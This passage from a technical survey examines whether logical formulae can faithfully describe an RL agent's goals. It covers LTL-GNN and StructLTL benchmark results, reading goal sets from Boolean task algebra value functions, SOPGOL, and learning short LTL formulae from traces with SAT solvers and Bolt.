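¬(bishop ∨ rook ∨ knight ∨ pawn) U queen,

the king has to reach a queen square and keep off the other pieces' squares until then. The avoid set consists of the seven assignments that contain some piece but not the queen. In the list of twelve, these are all the assignments without the queen, so a dictionary built from that list returns "¬queen". That formula is also true on every free square, and free squares are the only ones the king may use on the way. With the empty assignment included, the dictionary returns "(bishop ∨ rook ∨ knight ∨ pawn) ∧ ¬queen", which is correct.

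In a harder task, the king must avoid the squares of all five pieces until it reaches a square that the queen and the pawn share. The list of twelve assignments gives the avoid formula "¬(queen ∧ pawn)", which is again true on free squares. With thirteen assignments, no template fits, and the fallback produces ten conjunctions with fifty literals in total.

A policy could perform well even with the wrong formula, so good performance is no evidence that the formula is exact. The policy learns what each formula stands for from its training rewards. If those rewards don't penalise free squares, it will learn to walk on them whatever the formula's truth table. A person reading the formula, however, can interpret it only by its truth table.

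### Results in ChessWorld

Giuri and colleagues call their system LTL-GNN, after the graph neural network that reads the formulae. The network treats a formula as a tree, with propositions as leaves and operators as branching points, and passes information from the leaves to the root. In training, the king receives random sequences of reach and avoid formulae. It earns a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and −1 if it makes the current avoid formula true. The sequences get harder in three stages.

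The comparison includes DeepLTL and a variant of it with a Transformer, which could in principle learn how the assignments in a set relate to each other. Each system trained for 15 million steps on each of five random seeds. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, on new LTL instructions.

| Tasks | DeepLTL | Transformer | LTL-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach targets, nothing to avoid | 99.1 | 70.6 | 99.3 |
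| Avoid two pieces | 92.3 | 57.6 | 95.2 |
| Avoid three pieces, reach a shared square | 68.8 | 51.7 | 82.6 |
| Avoid four pieces, reach the fifth | 91.2 | 77.0 | 92.7 |
| Avoid all five, reach a shared square | 67.1 | 41.7 | 74.3 |
| Several conditions or stages | 91.5 | 76.6 | 93.6 |
| Targets containing "not" | 91.9 | 80.8 | 91.0 |
| Keep revisiting targets | 95.7 | 67.6 | 92.8 |
| Reach a target and stay there | 40.0 | 43.1 | 86.0 |
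| The same, with "and" or "not" in the target | 35.7 | 33.6 | 76.7 |

In the tasks the king can finish, LTL-GNN's advantage is mostly in the two groups that combine a shared target square with three or more pieces to avoid. In the other groups, the two systems are within three points of each other, and DeepLTL is slightly ahead when the target contains "not". This pattern fits the argument for formulae, since the overlap between assignments matters on shared squares.

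The gaps for staying on a target are much larger but rest on very few training runs. DeepLTL averages 40.0 with a standard deviation of 49.0, which is what two runs at 100 per cent and three at zero would give, so it seems to learn the skill perfectly in some runs and not at all in others. LTL-GNN averages 86.0 with a standard deviation of 28.0, which fits four runs at 100 and one at 30.

It's also hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the short formulae. LTL-GNN differs from DeepLTL both in what the policy receives and in the network that processes it. The Transformer was meant to test whether a more powerful network alone would be enough, but it did worse than plain DeepLTL on most groups of tasks, so it may have trained badly. A more direct test would be to give the graph network the trivial DNF for every set and measure how much performance drops.

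These experiments measure how well the policy performs, not whether the formulae explain its behaviour. The program writes the formulae from the given task's reach and avoid sets before the king moves, so they would be the same even if the king then went the wrong way. With three pieces to avoid, LTL-GNN fails in about one run in six, and in those runs the formulae still describe the instruction, whatever the king was heading for. The results do show that the formulae influence the policy, because the pieces don't move and the king needs the formulae to know which squares to go to. But a policy can respond to a formula without pursuing exactly the set that the formula describes.

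### StructLTL

In February 2026, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues replaced the dictionary with exact minimisation. Their system, StructLTL, runs the Quine–McCluskey algorithm on each reach set and each avoid set, and treats impossible assignments as don't-cares. For the goal set {pawn}, this gives "pawn ∧ ¬queen" whether or not the empty assignment can occur. The avoid set that took fifty literals in the dictionary's fallback shrinks to nine:

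knight ∨ (rook ∧ ¬pawn) ∨ (bishop ∧ ¬pawn) ∨ (queen ∧ ¬pawn) ∨ (pawn ∧ ¬queen).

The drawback is that every formula must be in DNF, so StructLTL can't use nested formulae such as the dictionary's "(bishop ∨ knight) ∧ rook".

Minimisation takes very little time at this scale. In a warehouse environment that also has five propositions, generating all the formulae for a task took between 3 and 13 milliseconds, while building the automaton took between 350 and 420 milliseconds. The program does both once per task, not at every step.

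#### What happens to the formulae afterwards

Two practical adjustments change what StructLTL's formulae mean, and the first concerns the avoid set. Jackermeier and Abate had already found that a policy becomes too restricted if it tries to avoid every stage off its route. DeepLTL therefore keeps an assignment in the avoid set only if the value function predicts a large enough loss from it, so the set can vary with the agent's position and with what the policy has learned. StructLTL uses a simpler rule, keeping only assignments that make the task impossible or send the automaton back to an earlier stage on the route.

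For F (pawn ∧ F rook), this rule removes the odd instruction to avoid squares that complete the task. "Pawn ∧ rook" leads forward, so it drops out of the avoid formula, and nothing is left to avoid at that step. The new avoid formula describes what the task forbids better than the old one did, but the reach and avoid formulae together no longer fully describe the automaton. An assignment that satisfied neither formula used to leave the stage unchanged, but now it might instead finish the task or switch to another route.

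The other adjustment affects reach formulae that contain "or". StructLTL splits such a formula into its terms and uses the value function to choose between them. A king whose reach formula is "(bishop ∧ rook) ∨ (knight ∧ rook)" receives either "bishop ∧ rook" or "knight ∧ rook", whichever looks easier from its square. In the warehouse, training never includes a reach formula with "or", so the policy doesn't have to learn to choose between alternatives.

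Each term is enough to achieve the goal, but neither covers the whole goal set. Someone who saw only "bishop ∧ rook" would wrongly conclude that a square under the knight and the rook doesn't count. To recover the goal, we have to join all the terms with "or" again.

Splitting also makes previously harmless ties matter, because the minimiser's arbitrary choice between equally short DNFs can change what the policy aims for. For example, the goal that at least one but not all of a, b and c be true has two equally short DNFs. The agent has a single option that covers both {a} and {a, c} only if the minimiser returns the DNF containing "a ∧ ¬b".

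#### Results in the warehouse and the coloured zones

In the warehouse, an agent moves between three fixed regions and can pick up and put down crates and vases. The propositions describe the agent's region and what it is carrying, so several are often true at once. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues trained each system ten times for 200 million steps and tested each policy on 512 runs per task.

In the February version of the paper, StructLTL succeeded in 84 to 97 per cent of runs on the five most complex finite tasks, compared with 52 to 67 per cent for DeepLTL and 6 to 63 per cent for LTL2Action. One of these tasks is to pick up a crate and leave it in region B without putting it down on the way. StructLTL completed it in 95 per cent of runs, DeepLTL in 67 and LTL2Action in 41. On one simpler task, however, StructLTL succeeded in 80 per cent of runs and DeepLTL in 88.

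The same paper includes an environment with coloured zones that never overlap, so at most one proposition is true at a time. StructLTL scored 96 to 99 per cent there, and DeepLTL scored 91 to 98. The gap is much smaller than on the hard warehouse tasks, as one would expect if the formulae help mainly when propositions overlap. But StructLTL also has a new mechanism for looking ahead to later steps, which could account for some of the difference in both environments.

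A revised version adds a test of whether the policy can handle combinations it hasn't seen, using six tasks built on conjunctions of three propositions. In three of them, the agent has to be in a particular region while carrying both a crate and a vase. The other three also require it to put both objects down before leaving the region. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues conclude that their representation makes this generalisation possible. Of all their experiments, this one bears most directly on whether the parts of a formula matter to the policy, because a policy that had only memorised a response to each familiar formula would have no response to a new one. But a high score would show only that the policy can act on the new formula, not that it combines the three conditions as the formula does. It might, for example, collect the objects and go to the region as separate habits.

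StructLTL's network is structured like a DNF. It has a vector for each proposition and a learned operation for "not". It adds up the literals in each term, then adds up the terms. When the researchers replaced this with a graph network like the one in LTL-GNN, the policy learned quickly at first but became unstable as the formulae grew more complex. A network that took the formula as a plain list of symbols also did worse. These comparisons test ways of encoding a formula for the policy. All of them use minimised formulae, so they don't show what minimisation contributes.

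Another experiment shows how behaviour can differ from the formula even when the policy follows it correctly. In a modified version of the coloured zones, all the green zones disappear once the agent enters a purple one. The task

F ((purple ∨ red) ∧ F green)

asks the agent to visit purple or red and then green. Going to purple first makes the task impossible, so a good policy goes to red. StructLTL succeeded in 95 per cent of runs, DeepLTL in 77, and GenZ-LTL, a system that considers one subgoal at a time, in 49. Someone who watched the successful runs might well describe the goal as "avoid purple, visit red, then visit green". The instruction doesn't mention avoiding purple or prefer red, and both come from the way the environment works.

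### Formulae attached to the stages

Both LTL-GNN and StructLTL have to build the whole automaton and list the routes through it before the agent starts. Abate, De Giacomo, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* that this takes too much computation for complicated tasks, and that LTL-GNN shares this drawback with DeepLTL.

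Their alternative attaches temporal formulae to the stages instead of Boolean formulae to the arrows. The main formula at each stage describes what remains to be done. For F red ∧ F G yellow, the agent has to visit red and eventually stay in yellow for ever. Once it has visited red, the main formula becomes F G yellow. A task like G F red, which requires the agent to keep returning to red, never gets shorter, so the stage carries a second formula, F red, which restarts after each visit. The program can work out these labels one stage at a time, as the agent reaches them, and no longer has to turn sets of assignments into formulae.

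Such a label has an advantage over a reach formula as a statement of the goal because it covers everything the agent still has to do, including alternatives that the value function would not have selected, and doesn't depend on the agent's position. But it too comes from the instruction, so an agent that ignored its task would have the same labels until it happened to make progress.

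## The case that the readout can be exact

In the systems described so far, the formula comes from the instruction, not from the agent. Another kind of agent learns a separate set of values for each goal it could reach. If those values show which goals the agent treats as worth reaching, then the agent already stores its goal set, and writing a formula for that set only changes the notation. This comes close to proving that the readout is exact for this kind of agent.

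### A value for every goal

*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* considers many tasks in one environment. The tasks share the same states, actions, transitions and rewards along the way, as well as a set of goal states that end the run when reached. They differ only in the reward at each goal, which is either a fixed high value or a fixed low one, so a task is defined by which goals give the high reward. One reviewer criticized this, calling the contribution "a boolean algebra for goal state sets in shortest-path problems", but it is an advantage for anyone who wants a readout.

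Take an environment with four goals and two propositions, p and q. Only p is true at g1, both are true at g2, only q is true at g3, and neither is true at g4. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, reaching a desired goal gives 2, and reaching any other goal gives −0.1. The agent is currently 3 moves from g1, 8 from g2, 5 from g3 and 4 from g4. The desired goals are g2 and g3 in task A, and g1 and g2 in task B.

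An ordinary value function records only the best result available. For task A this is 1.5, from walking five moves to g3. For task B it is 1.7, from walking three moves to g1. If the agent has to satisfy both tasks at once, only g2 satisfies both, and it is worth 1.2. Neither 1.5 nor 1.7 contains any information about g2, so no rule for combining the two numbers can recover 1.2.

The extended value function solves this, because Q̄(s, g, a) depends on the goal g as well as on the state s and the action a. The agent learns it from a modified reward, which adds a penalty for ending the run at any goal other than g. The penalty must be large enough that no difference in reward along the way could outweigh it. A goal's slice is the set of values for that goal across all states and actions. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value in any slice.

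Two special tasks serve as reference points: the "every goal" task, in which all goals pay the high amount, and the "no goal" task, in which all pay the low one. With these, logic on tasks becomes arithmetic on values:

- A AND B: take the smaller of the two values, for each state, goal and action.
- A OR B: take the larger.
- NOT A: add the values of the "every goal" and "no goal" tasks, and subtract A's.

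The table shows the value of the best action towards each goal from the agent's current state.

| Task | g1 {p} | g2 {p, q} | g3 {q} | g4 { } |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| No goal | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| A | −0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 1.7 | 1.2 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| A AND B | −0.4 | 1.2 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| A OR B | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| NOT A | 1.7 | −0.9 | −0.6 | 1.6 |

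The highest entry for "A AND B" is 1.2, as it should be. The original experiments included a grid of four rooms with a goal in each. An agent that had learned only "go to a top room" and "go to a left room" could carry out all sixteen tasks on the four goals without further training. One of these was to go to the bottom right room, which was not a target in either learned task.

### Reading the set slice by slice

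Every entry in the lower five rows of the table copies the entry for the same goal in one of the top two rows. In June 2026, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof proved that this always happens in deterministic environments. The value of heading for g is the sum of the rewards along the best route to g, plus the final reward at g. The route is the same for every task, so only the final reward can differ. That reward has two possible values, so the slice for g is either the one from the "every goal" task or the one from the "no goal" task.

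We can therefore read the goal set by checking, for each goal, which of the two reference slices the agent's slice matches. Task A's slice matches the "every goal" slice at g2 and g3, whose assignments are {p, q} and {q}, so its formula is q. Task B's matches it at g1 and g2, so its formula is p. "A AND B" gives p ∧ q, "A OR B" gives p ∨ q, and "NOT A" gives ¬q. Because the four goals have different assignments, each of the sixteen possible goal sets has an exact formula.

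The references are necessary because the size of a value doesn't show whether the agent desires the goal. A desired goal 25 moves away has a value of −0.5, which is lower than the −0.2 of an undesired goal one move away. The two are easiest to tell apart at the goal itself, where no moves remain and the value is 2 if the goal is desired and −0.1 if it isn't. The procedure therefore recovers the rewards that the agent learned to expect.

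Nangue Tasse (2024), in *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition*, had already proved the match between goal sets and value functions in both directions. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, who credit a 2022 paper by Nangue Tasse and colleagues with first noticing the pattern, want to save computation. The original method learned the two reference tasks plus a number of base tasks that grows with the logarithm of the number of goals. With forty goals, that is eight value functions, but two are enough to assemble the solution to any of the 2⁴⁰ tasks (about a trillion).

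#### Why values can show more than behaviour

In this setting the "every goal" and "no goal" tasks produce the same behaviour, so an observer could not tell them apart by watching the agents. If every goal gives a reward of 2, the agent should walk to the nearest one. If every goal gives −0.1, it should still walk to the nearest one, because each extra move reduces its total reward. But the values for the two tasks differ by 2.1 in every slice, so the readout distinguishes them.

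There is also a good argument that the readout is faithful for these agents, at least in the environment where they learned their values. The agent chooses its actions by comparing slices, so the slices guide it. An engineer can test this by replacing the "no goal" slice for g4 with the "every goal" slice, after which the agent starts to treat g4 as worth reaching. The composition method of Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof consists of choosing between these two slices for each goal. In their grids of rooms, the assembled policies became optimal once the two value functions had enough training.

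Knowing the goal set isn't enough to predict where the agent will go. The difference of 2.1 between the two rewards equals the penalty for 21 moves. If the only desired goal is more than 21 moves farther away than an undesired one, the best policy is to end the run at the undesired goal. The readout "q" would then be correct even though the agent walks to a place where q is false. To rule this out, the designer has to make the difference in reward larger than any possible saving in move penalties.

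### From the goal set to a formula

The remaining step is to write a formula for the set. The recipe for a trivial DNF is enough, and engineers also call its result a sum of products. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman built this step into an agent in *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* (2022). Their algorithm, SOPGOL, receives one task after another and keeps a library of the ones it has learned. The variables in its formulae are these past tasks, not propositions about the environment. For each new task, SOPGOL does the following:

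1. It records a 1 for each goal that pays the high reward and a 0 for each goal that pays the low one.
2. It writes the trivial DNF for the goals with a 1, treating each past task as a proposition that is true of the goals it desires.
3. It checks whether the formula, applied to the stored records of the past tasks, reproduces the new record. If so, it combines the stored value functions in the same way and can act immediately. If not, it learns a new value function, using the combined one as a head start.

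The check in the last step matters because the recipe can fail. Nangue Tasse describes a test in a room with boxes, balls and keys in five colours, which makes fifteen goals. The agent had already learned to pick up green objects, blue objects, yellow objects and keys, and the new task was to pick up a yellow box. SOPGOL produced the formula "yellow, and not green, not blue and not a key". A yellow ball also satisfies this formula, since nothing in the library separates boxes from balls. The same problem arises when two squares share an assignment, but here the algorithm detected the mismatch and went on to learn the task.

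A designer who knows the goals in advance can avoid the problem by numbering them in binary and creating one base task for each digit. The fifteen objects then need four base tasks, Ma to Md. Each object has a different combination of these tasks, so every goal set has an exact formula. The formula for the yellow box is "Ma ∧ Mb ∧ Mc ∧ Md", but a reader would need the numbering table to know that.

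The formulae aren't always as short as they could be either. One test task in this setting desires eight of the fifteen objects, and the formula Nangue Tasse reports for it has six terms and twenty literals. No object has the number 0000, so that combination is a don't-care. If we use it as one, the formula

(Ma ∧ Mc) ∨ (¬Mb ∧ ¬Md) ∨ (¬Ma ∧ ¬Mc ∧ ¬Md) ∨ (¬Ma ∧ ¬Mb ∧ ¬Mc)

picks out the same eight objects with ten literals. For another test task, the thesis prints a formula that is true of only six objects, although its own table marks seven as desired. This is probably a printing mistake, and anyone can find it by going through the fifteen cases.

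### Goals with several stages

The algebra covers tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, so its formulae all have an implicit "eventually" in front. Skill Machines, a later system by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, extends it to tasks in LTL, such as delivering coffee to an office without breaking any decorations on the way. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof explain that a planner starts from an automaton for the task and gives each stage a Boolean formula. The agent composes the value function for the current formula and follows it until the propositions that end the stage come true, then does the same for the next stage.

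In Skill Machines, the goals are truth assignments instead of places. In one environment, a simulated robot has three propositions, for a cylinder, buttons and blue regions, and a fourth variable that records whether it has entered a blue region when it shouldn't. These four variables give 2⁴ = 16 goals. Nobody has to translate states into assignments afterwards, and no two goals can share an assignment. An extra action lets the agent declare that it has finished.

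Reading the slices at a given moment would recover the current stage's formula but not the order of the stages, which only the automaton contains. An observer would need both the formulae and their order to reconstruct the LTL task. The planner wrote each formula from the instruction, as in the systems that give formulae to the policy.

### When the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that the agent's values are optimal, that reaching a goal ends the run, that each goal gives one of two possible rewards, and that actions have deterministic outcomes.

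If goals can have more than two reward values, a set of goals no longer describes the task. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and one goal has a reward of 0.5. The rule for NOT gives 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the goal has the same reward under the task and its negation. "A OR NOT A" should be the "every goal" task, but this goal's reward is still only 0.5. Nangue Tasse shows that AND, OR and NOT remain usable for such tasks, though they no longer obey all the laws of Boolean logic. A readout would have to round 0.5 up or down, and either choice would misstate how much the agent values that goal.

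#### Uncertain moves

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also give a counterexample for environments where actions have uncertain outcomes. A small version has two goals, g1 and g2, and three actions. The first action leads to g1 and the second to g2, each with a penalty of 0.5. The third leads to g1 or g2 with equal probability and has a penalty of 0.125. Reaching a desired goal gives a reward of 1, and reaching an undesired one gives 0.

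If the agent desires only g1, the first action is best, with a value of 0.5 against 0.375 for the third. If it desires both goals, the third is best, with 0.875 against 0.5. But in the slice for g1, the third action ends at the wrong goal half the time. With a penalty of −2 for the wrong goal, its value there is −0.625, and it is just as low in the slice for g2. An agent that compares slices will therefore never choose the third action. The full counterexample has an action for every non-empty set of goals, and each action is best for exactly one task, so ten goals give ten slices but 1,023 different best actions.

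The readout still works here. In the slice for g1, the modified reward depends on the task only through the reward for reaching g1. Two tasks in which g1 is desired therefore pose the same problem in that slice and have the same solution, whether or not the moves are certain. Nangue Tasse likewise notes that the proofs about composing these value functions don't rely on moves being certain. In the small example, both slices match the "every goal" task, and the readout correctly identifies g1 and g2 as the goals the agent desires.

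Comparing slices does not produce the best policy here, so an agent that chooses this way has an exact readout but acts worse than it could. An agent that takes the third action must be using some other calculation, so a table of slices found inside it would not explain its choice. The argument that the readout is faithful therefore depends on the agent choosing actions by comparing slices, and in uncertain environments a well-trained agent has a reason to choose differently.

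With more general rewards, even the slices help little. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) studies ordinary value functions when moves have uncertain outcomes and rewards can differ between tasks in any state. The value of an OR task is at least the larger of the two original tasks' values, and the value of an AND task is at most the smaller. Because these are only bounds, they don't identify a goal set.

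### Learned values

Real agents learn their values from experience, so the values are only approximately right and a learned slice will rarely match either reference exactly. We can still check which reference is nearer. Nangue Tasse uses this comparison to redefine NOT. If the learned value is nearer to "no goal", the new operation returns the value from "every goal"; otherwise it returns the value from "no goal". The same comparison works as a readout, where a goal counts as desired if its slice is nearer to "every goal".

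The readout can be exact even when the values contain some error. Suppose the agent's values and both references are each off by at most ε. The distance to the correct reference is then at most 2ε, and the distance to the wrong one is at least the true gap minus 2ε, so the readout is certain to be right if ε is less than a quarter of the gap. With the rewards used above, the gap is 2.1, so the readout stays correct with errors of up to about 0.5. That margin is generous for a table of values, and a neural network could also stay within it if trained enough on every goal.

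Discounting shrinks the margin far from the goal. If γ is 0.95 and the rewards are 0 and 1, the gap is 1 at the goal but only 0.36 twenty moves away, where an error of 0.09 could cause a mistake. If the agent can't reach a goal from some state, the two references are identical there, so comparing with them gives no information. The readout should therefore compare the slices at or near each goal.

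A single mistake in the readout can change the formula. For task A, missing g3 turns "q" into "p ∧ q", wrongly adding g1 turns it into "p ∨ q", and wrongly adding g4 turns it into "¬p ∨ q". The risk grows with the number of goals. If the readout is right about each goal 99 per cent of the time and the mistakes are independent, it gets all fifteen objects right 86 per cent of the time, but all forty goals of a larger environment only 67 per cent of the time. Minimising the formula afterwards makes such mistakes harder to notice, because a wrong set can have a formula just as short and plausible as the right one.

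The timing of the rounding also matters. The original rule for NOT adds and subtracts three learned values, so its error can reach 3ε, while the errors for AND and OR never exceed ε. Nangue Tasse proves a bound of ε for the new NOT as well, but the proof assumes that the nearer reference is the right one. If it isn't, the error is about as large as the whole gap.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof saw the effect of accumulated errors in a grid with sixteen goals, where the agent's moves often slipped in a random direction. They compared the original arithmetic on learned values with their own method, which does the logic on goal sets first and then looks up the slices. When half the moves slipped, their method earned 0.51 more per run on tasks in which 20 to 40 per cent of the literals were negated, and 1.34 more on tasks in which 60 to 80 per cent were. The advantage disappeared in a video game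 that the agent played from images, but only one of the five tasks in that game contained a negation.

For a readout, this suggests deciding about each goal first and doing all the logic afterwards. The experiments don't show how reliable those decisions would be, because they measure the rewards the policies earned. A policy can earn a high reward with a few slices on the wrong side if the agent seldom has a reason to visit those goals.

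### From theorem to method

Researchers in this area have said from the start that they hope for interpretability. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* looks forward to "safer agents whose goals are readily interpretable by humans". But the formulae are mainly used to turn a person's description into an agent's behaviour, rather than to interpret the agent. In *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman value logical composition as an understandable way to specify tasks. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof present their theorem as a more efficient way to compose value functions, and don't propose using it to identify an agent's goal.

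SOPGOL comes closest to an exact readout. According to *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition*, the agent can produce an "interpretable Boolean expression of its understanding of the current task" as a side effect of reusing what it has learned. In *Generalisation in Lifelong RL via Logical Composition*, a talk on the same work, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2022) list interpretability among its benefits.

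However, SOPGOL builds its formula from the rewards it receives at the goals, not from the values it has learned. Suppose a training fault left the agent's value function favouring yellow balls, while its recorded rewards still marked yellow boxes. SOPGOL would output the formula for yellow boxes, but the agent would go to the yellow balls. Comparing the learned slices with the two references would expose the fault. That readout follows from the theorem, but none of these works tests it on an agent whose goal the experimenters had hidden.

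## Finding short temporal formulae for sets of traces

The slices of a value function show which goals an agent desires but not the order in which it pursues them. To describe a goal like "first a pawn square, then a rook square", we need a formula for a set of traces instead of a set of assignments. Such a set is usually infinite, so the search starts from a sample of traces that should satisfy the formula and traces that should not. The task is to find the smallest LTL formula that is true of all the former and false of all the latter. A formula's size is the number of propositions and operators in it, counting repeats, so F (a ∧ F b) has size 5.

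Finding a short temporal formula for a set of traces resembles Boolean minimisation, except that the sample leaves out almost every trace the agent could produce. The missing traces are in effect don't-cares, so a formula can fit the sample perfectly and still be wrong about the next run.

### An example with four traces

Suppose the intended goal is "a, then b", and someone has sorted four short runs:

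- Wanted: {a}{b} and {c}{a}{b}
- Unwanted: {b}{a} and {a}{c}

The runs are finite, so X requires a next step, and G covers every step to the end of the run. The intended formula, F (a ∧ F b), separates the two pairs, but so do two formulae of size 3. X F b means that b is true at some point after the first step. G F b means that, at every step, b is true then or later. Since this includes the last step, it is equivalent to saying that the run ends in b. No formula of size 1 or 2 separates the pairs, so a program that minimises size will return a formula with one of these two meanings, and neither formula contains a.

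More traces can rule them out:

| Trace | Label | F (a ∧ F b) | X F b | G F b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a}{b} | wanted | true | true | true |
| {c}{a}{b} | wanted | true | true | true |
| {b}{a} | unwanted | false | false | false |
| {a}{c} | unwanted | false | false | false |
| {a}{b}{c} | new, wanted | true | true | false |
| {c}{b} | new, unwanted | false | true | true |

The trace {a}{b}{c} achieves "a, then b", so it is wanted. This eliminates G F b but not the other short formula, X F b. Adding {c}{b}, which is unwanted because a never happens in it, eliminates X F b as well.

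No formula of size 4 or less separates all six traces using the operators ¬, ∧, ∨, →, X, F, G and U. The intended formula is now among the shortest that do, but it ties with F (a ∧ X b), which requires b immediately after a. Choosing between them would require another trace, {a}{c}{b}. If the grammar also includes exclusive or, c ⊕ X b separates the six traces with size 4, although it has little to do with the goal.

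The shortest formula contains only as much of the goal as is needed to exclude the unwanted traces in the sample. If every unwanted trace contains *a*, the formula may omit *a*. Several formulae may tie for shortest, and they can classify new runs differently.

### Searching with a SAT solver

Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, find a shortest formula without using templates. Their program tries size 1, then size 2, and so on. For each size n, it builds a Boolean formula that is satisfiable exactly when some LTL formula of size n separates the traces. A SAT solver then either finds values that make the Boolean formula true or proves that there are none. The first size for which it finds such values is the minimum.

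The program treats the unknown LTL formula as n numbered nodes, each holding a proposition or an operator. The Boolean formula has three kinds of variables:

- Symbol variables record which proposition or operator each node holds.
- Link variables record which nodes each operator applies to.
- Truth variables record, for each trace and each step, whether the part of the formula that ends at a given node is true from that step on.

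Some constraints ensure that the nodes form a proper formula. For example, each node holds exactly one symbol, and an operator can apply only to nodes with lower numbers. Other constraints define the operators. If node 3 holds X and applies to node 2, then node 3 is true at a step exactly when node 2 is true at the next one. The last node must be true at the first step of every wanted trace and false at the first step of every unwanted one.

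For the original four traces, the solver finds nothing at sizes 1 and 2. At size 3 it might put b in node 1, F in node 2 and X in node 3. The truth variables then take these values, with one digit per step:

| Node | {a}{b} | {c}{a}{b} | {b}{a} | {a}{c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: b | 01 | 001 | 10 | 00 |
| 2: F b | 11 | 111 | 10 | 00 |
| 3: X F b | 10 | 110 | 00 | 00 |

In the last row, the first digits are 1, 1, 0 and 0, as the labels require.

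The search always ends, because a separating formula exists whenever no trace is in both lists. We can build one by describing the first step at which each wanted trace differs from each unwanted one and joining the descriptions. In the example, this gives "(a ∧ X b) ∨ c", which is true of any run that starts with c. Like the trivial DNF, this formula only records the data, and Neider and Gavran reject such formulae as overfitting. They prefer small formulae because people find them easier to understand.

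They also point out that several non-equivalent formulae can tie for the smallest size. Their method can return any of these, but a user can request more solutions from the solver. In the example, this would show that both X F b and G F b fit.

Neider and Gavran count a repeated part of a formula only once toward its size, and the original version of their method works on infinite runs that end in a loop. They tested it on 192 samples generated from common LTL patterns, and it often ran out of time on those with more than about 2,000 steps in total. Their second method finds formulae for small subsets of the traces and combines them in a decision tree. With the best settings, it finished all 192 samples in an average of 21 seconds each, but its formulae were on average 1.41 times as large as the first method's.

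### Enumeration and Bolt

The other approach is to list formulae in order of size and test each one. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) bounds the work this takes for formulae built from F, G, X, "and" and "or". With three propositions there are at most 32ᵏ formulae of size k, a limit of about 34 million for size 5 and a trillion for size 8. The number of traces matters much less, because testing time grows only in proportion to it.

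Mojtaba Valizadeh, Nathanaël Fijalkow and Martin Berger published a much faster version in 2024. Their program stores each formula's truth values as strings of bits, like the rows of the last table. It computes a larger formula's strings from those of its parts. For example, adding X shifts each string one place to the left. If two formulae have identical strings on every trace, the program keeps only one.

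Dropping these duplicates never makes the program miss the smallest size, but it can remove the intended formula. On the original four traces, the intended formula F (a ∧ F b) has the strings 10, 110, 00 and 00, the same as X F b, so the program would discard it as a duplicate even if it continued to size 5.

#### Combining small formulae

*LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) presents Bolt, a tool that lists temporal formulae up to size 8 in this way. If none separates the traces, Bolt combines these formulae using only "and" and "or".

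*A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where combining formulae helps. A robot has to collect rubbish from an office (o) and then take it to a container (c), without crossing a wet area (w). The rest of the building is a hallway (h). The sample has one wanted run, h h h h o h c h, and three unwanted runs. In one unwanted run the robot reaches the container before the office, and in the other two it crosses the wet area. F (o ∧ F X c) excludes the first unwanted run and G ¬w excludes the other two, so joining the formulae with "and" separates the wanted run from the unwanted ones.

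The general problem is called Boolean Set Cover. Each available formula defines the set of traces that satisfy it, and the task is to find the smallest formula that combines these sets by union and intersection to give exactly the wanted traces. A solution exists if, for every wanted trace and every unwanted trace, some available formula is true of the wanted one and false of the unwanted one. This condition is easy to check, but finding the smallest solution is NP-complete.

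Bolt therefore searches approximately, keeping the 100 combinations at each size that classify the most traces correctly and building larger ones from them. If it reaches size 70 without finding a separating formula, it splits either the wanted or the unwanted traces in half, solves each half separately and combines the resulting formulae. This always produces a separating formula if the available formulae allow one, but not necessarily the shortest.

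Bolt also discards a formula if another, no larger, correctly classifies every trace the first one does. Checking this exactly means comparing millions of formulae in pairs, so Bolt checks only the most promising candidates. Bathie and colleagues justify this shortcut with the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which no exact method can be much faster than comparing all pairs. The 3-SAT algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic released in October 2026 refute both that hypothesis and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, so a much faster exact check may be possible.

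#### Speed and size

Bathie and colleagues compared Bolt with Raha and colleagues' tool, Scarlet, on 15,595 tasks, with a 60-second limit per task. The size columns give the average ratio of the length of a tool's formula to the length of the shortest one that any tool in the study found.

| Tasks | Number | Solved by Scarlet | Solved by Bolt | Size, Scarlet | Size, Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
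| All | 15,595 | 11,468 | 14,374 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| Stages joined by U | 2,160 | 1,188 | 2,160 | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| Several targets in any order | 1,800 | 1,304 | 1,082 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| One wanted trace and many near-copies | 500 | 3 | 304 | 1.65 | 1.16 |

Bolt was more than 100 times faster than Scarlet on over 70 per cent of the tasks, and its formula was at least as short on 98 per cent. Bolt averaged 2.05 seconds on the tasks it solved, and Scarlet averaged 4.21 seconds on those it solved. Scarlet doesn't use U, which puts it at a disadvantage on the tasks in the second row. On the 11,038 tasks where both could run, Valizadeh and colleagues' program, which uses a graphics processor, solved 10,948 and Bolt solved 10,259.

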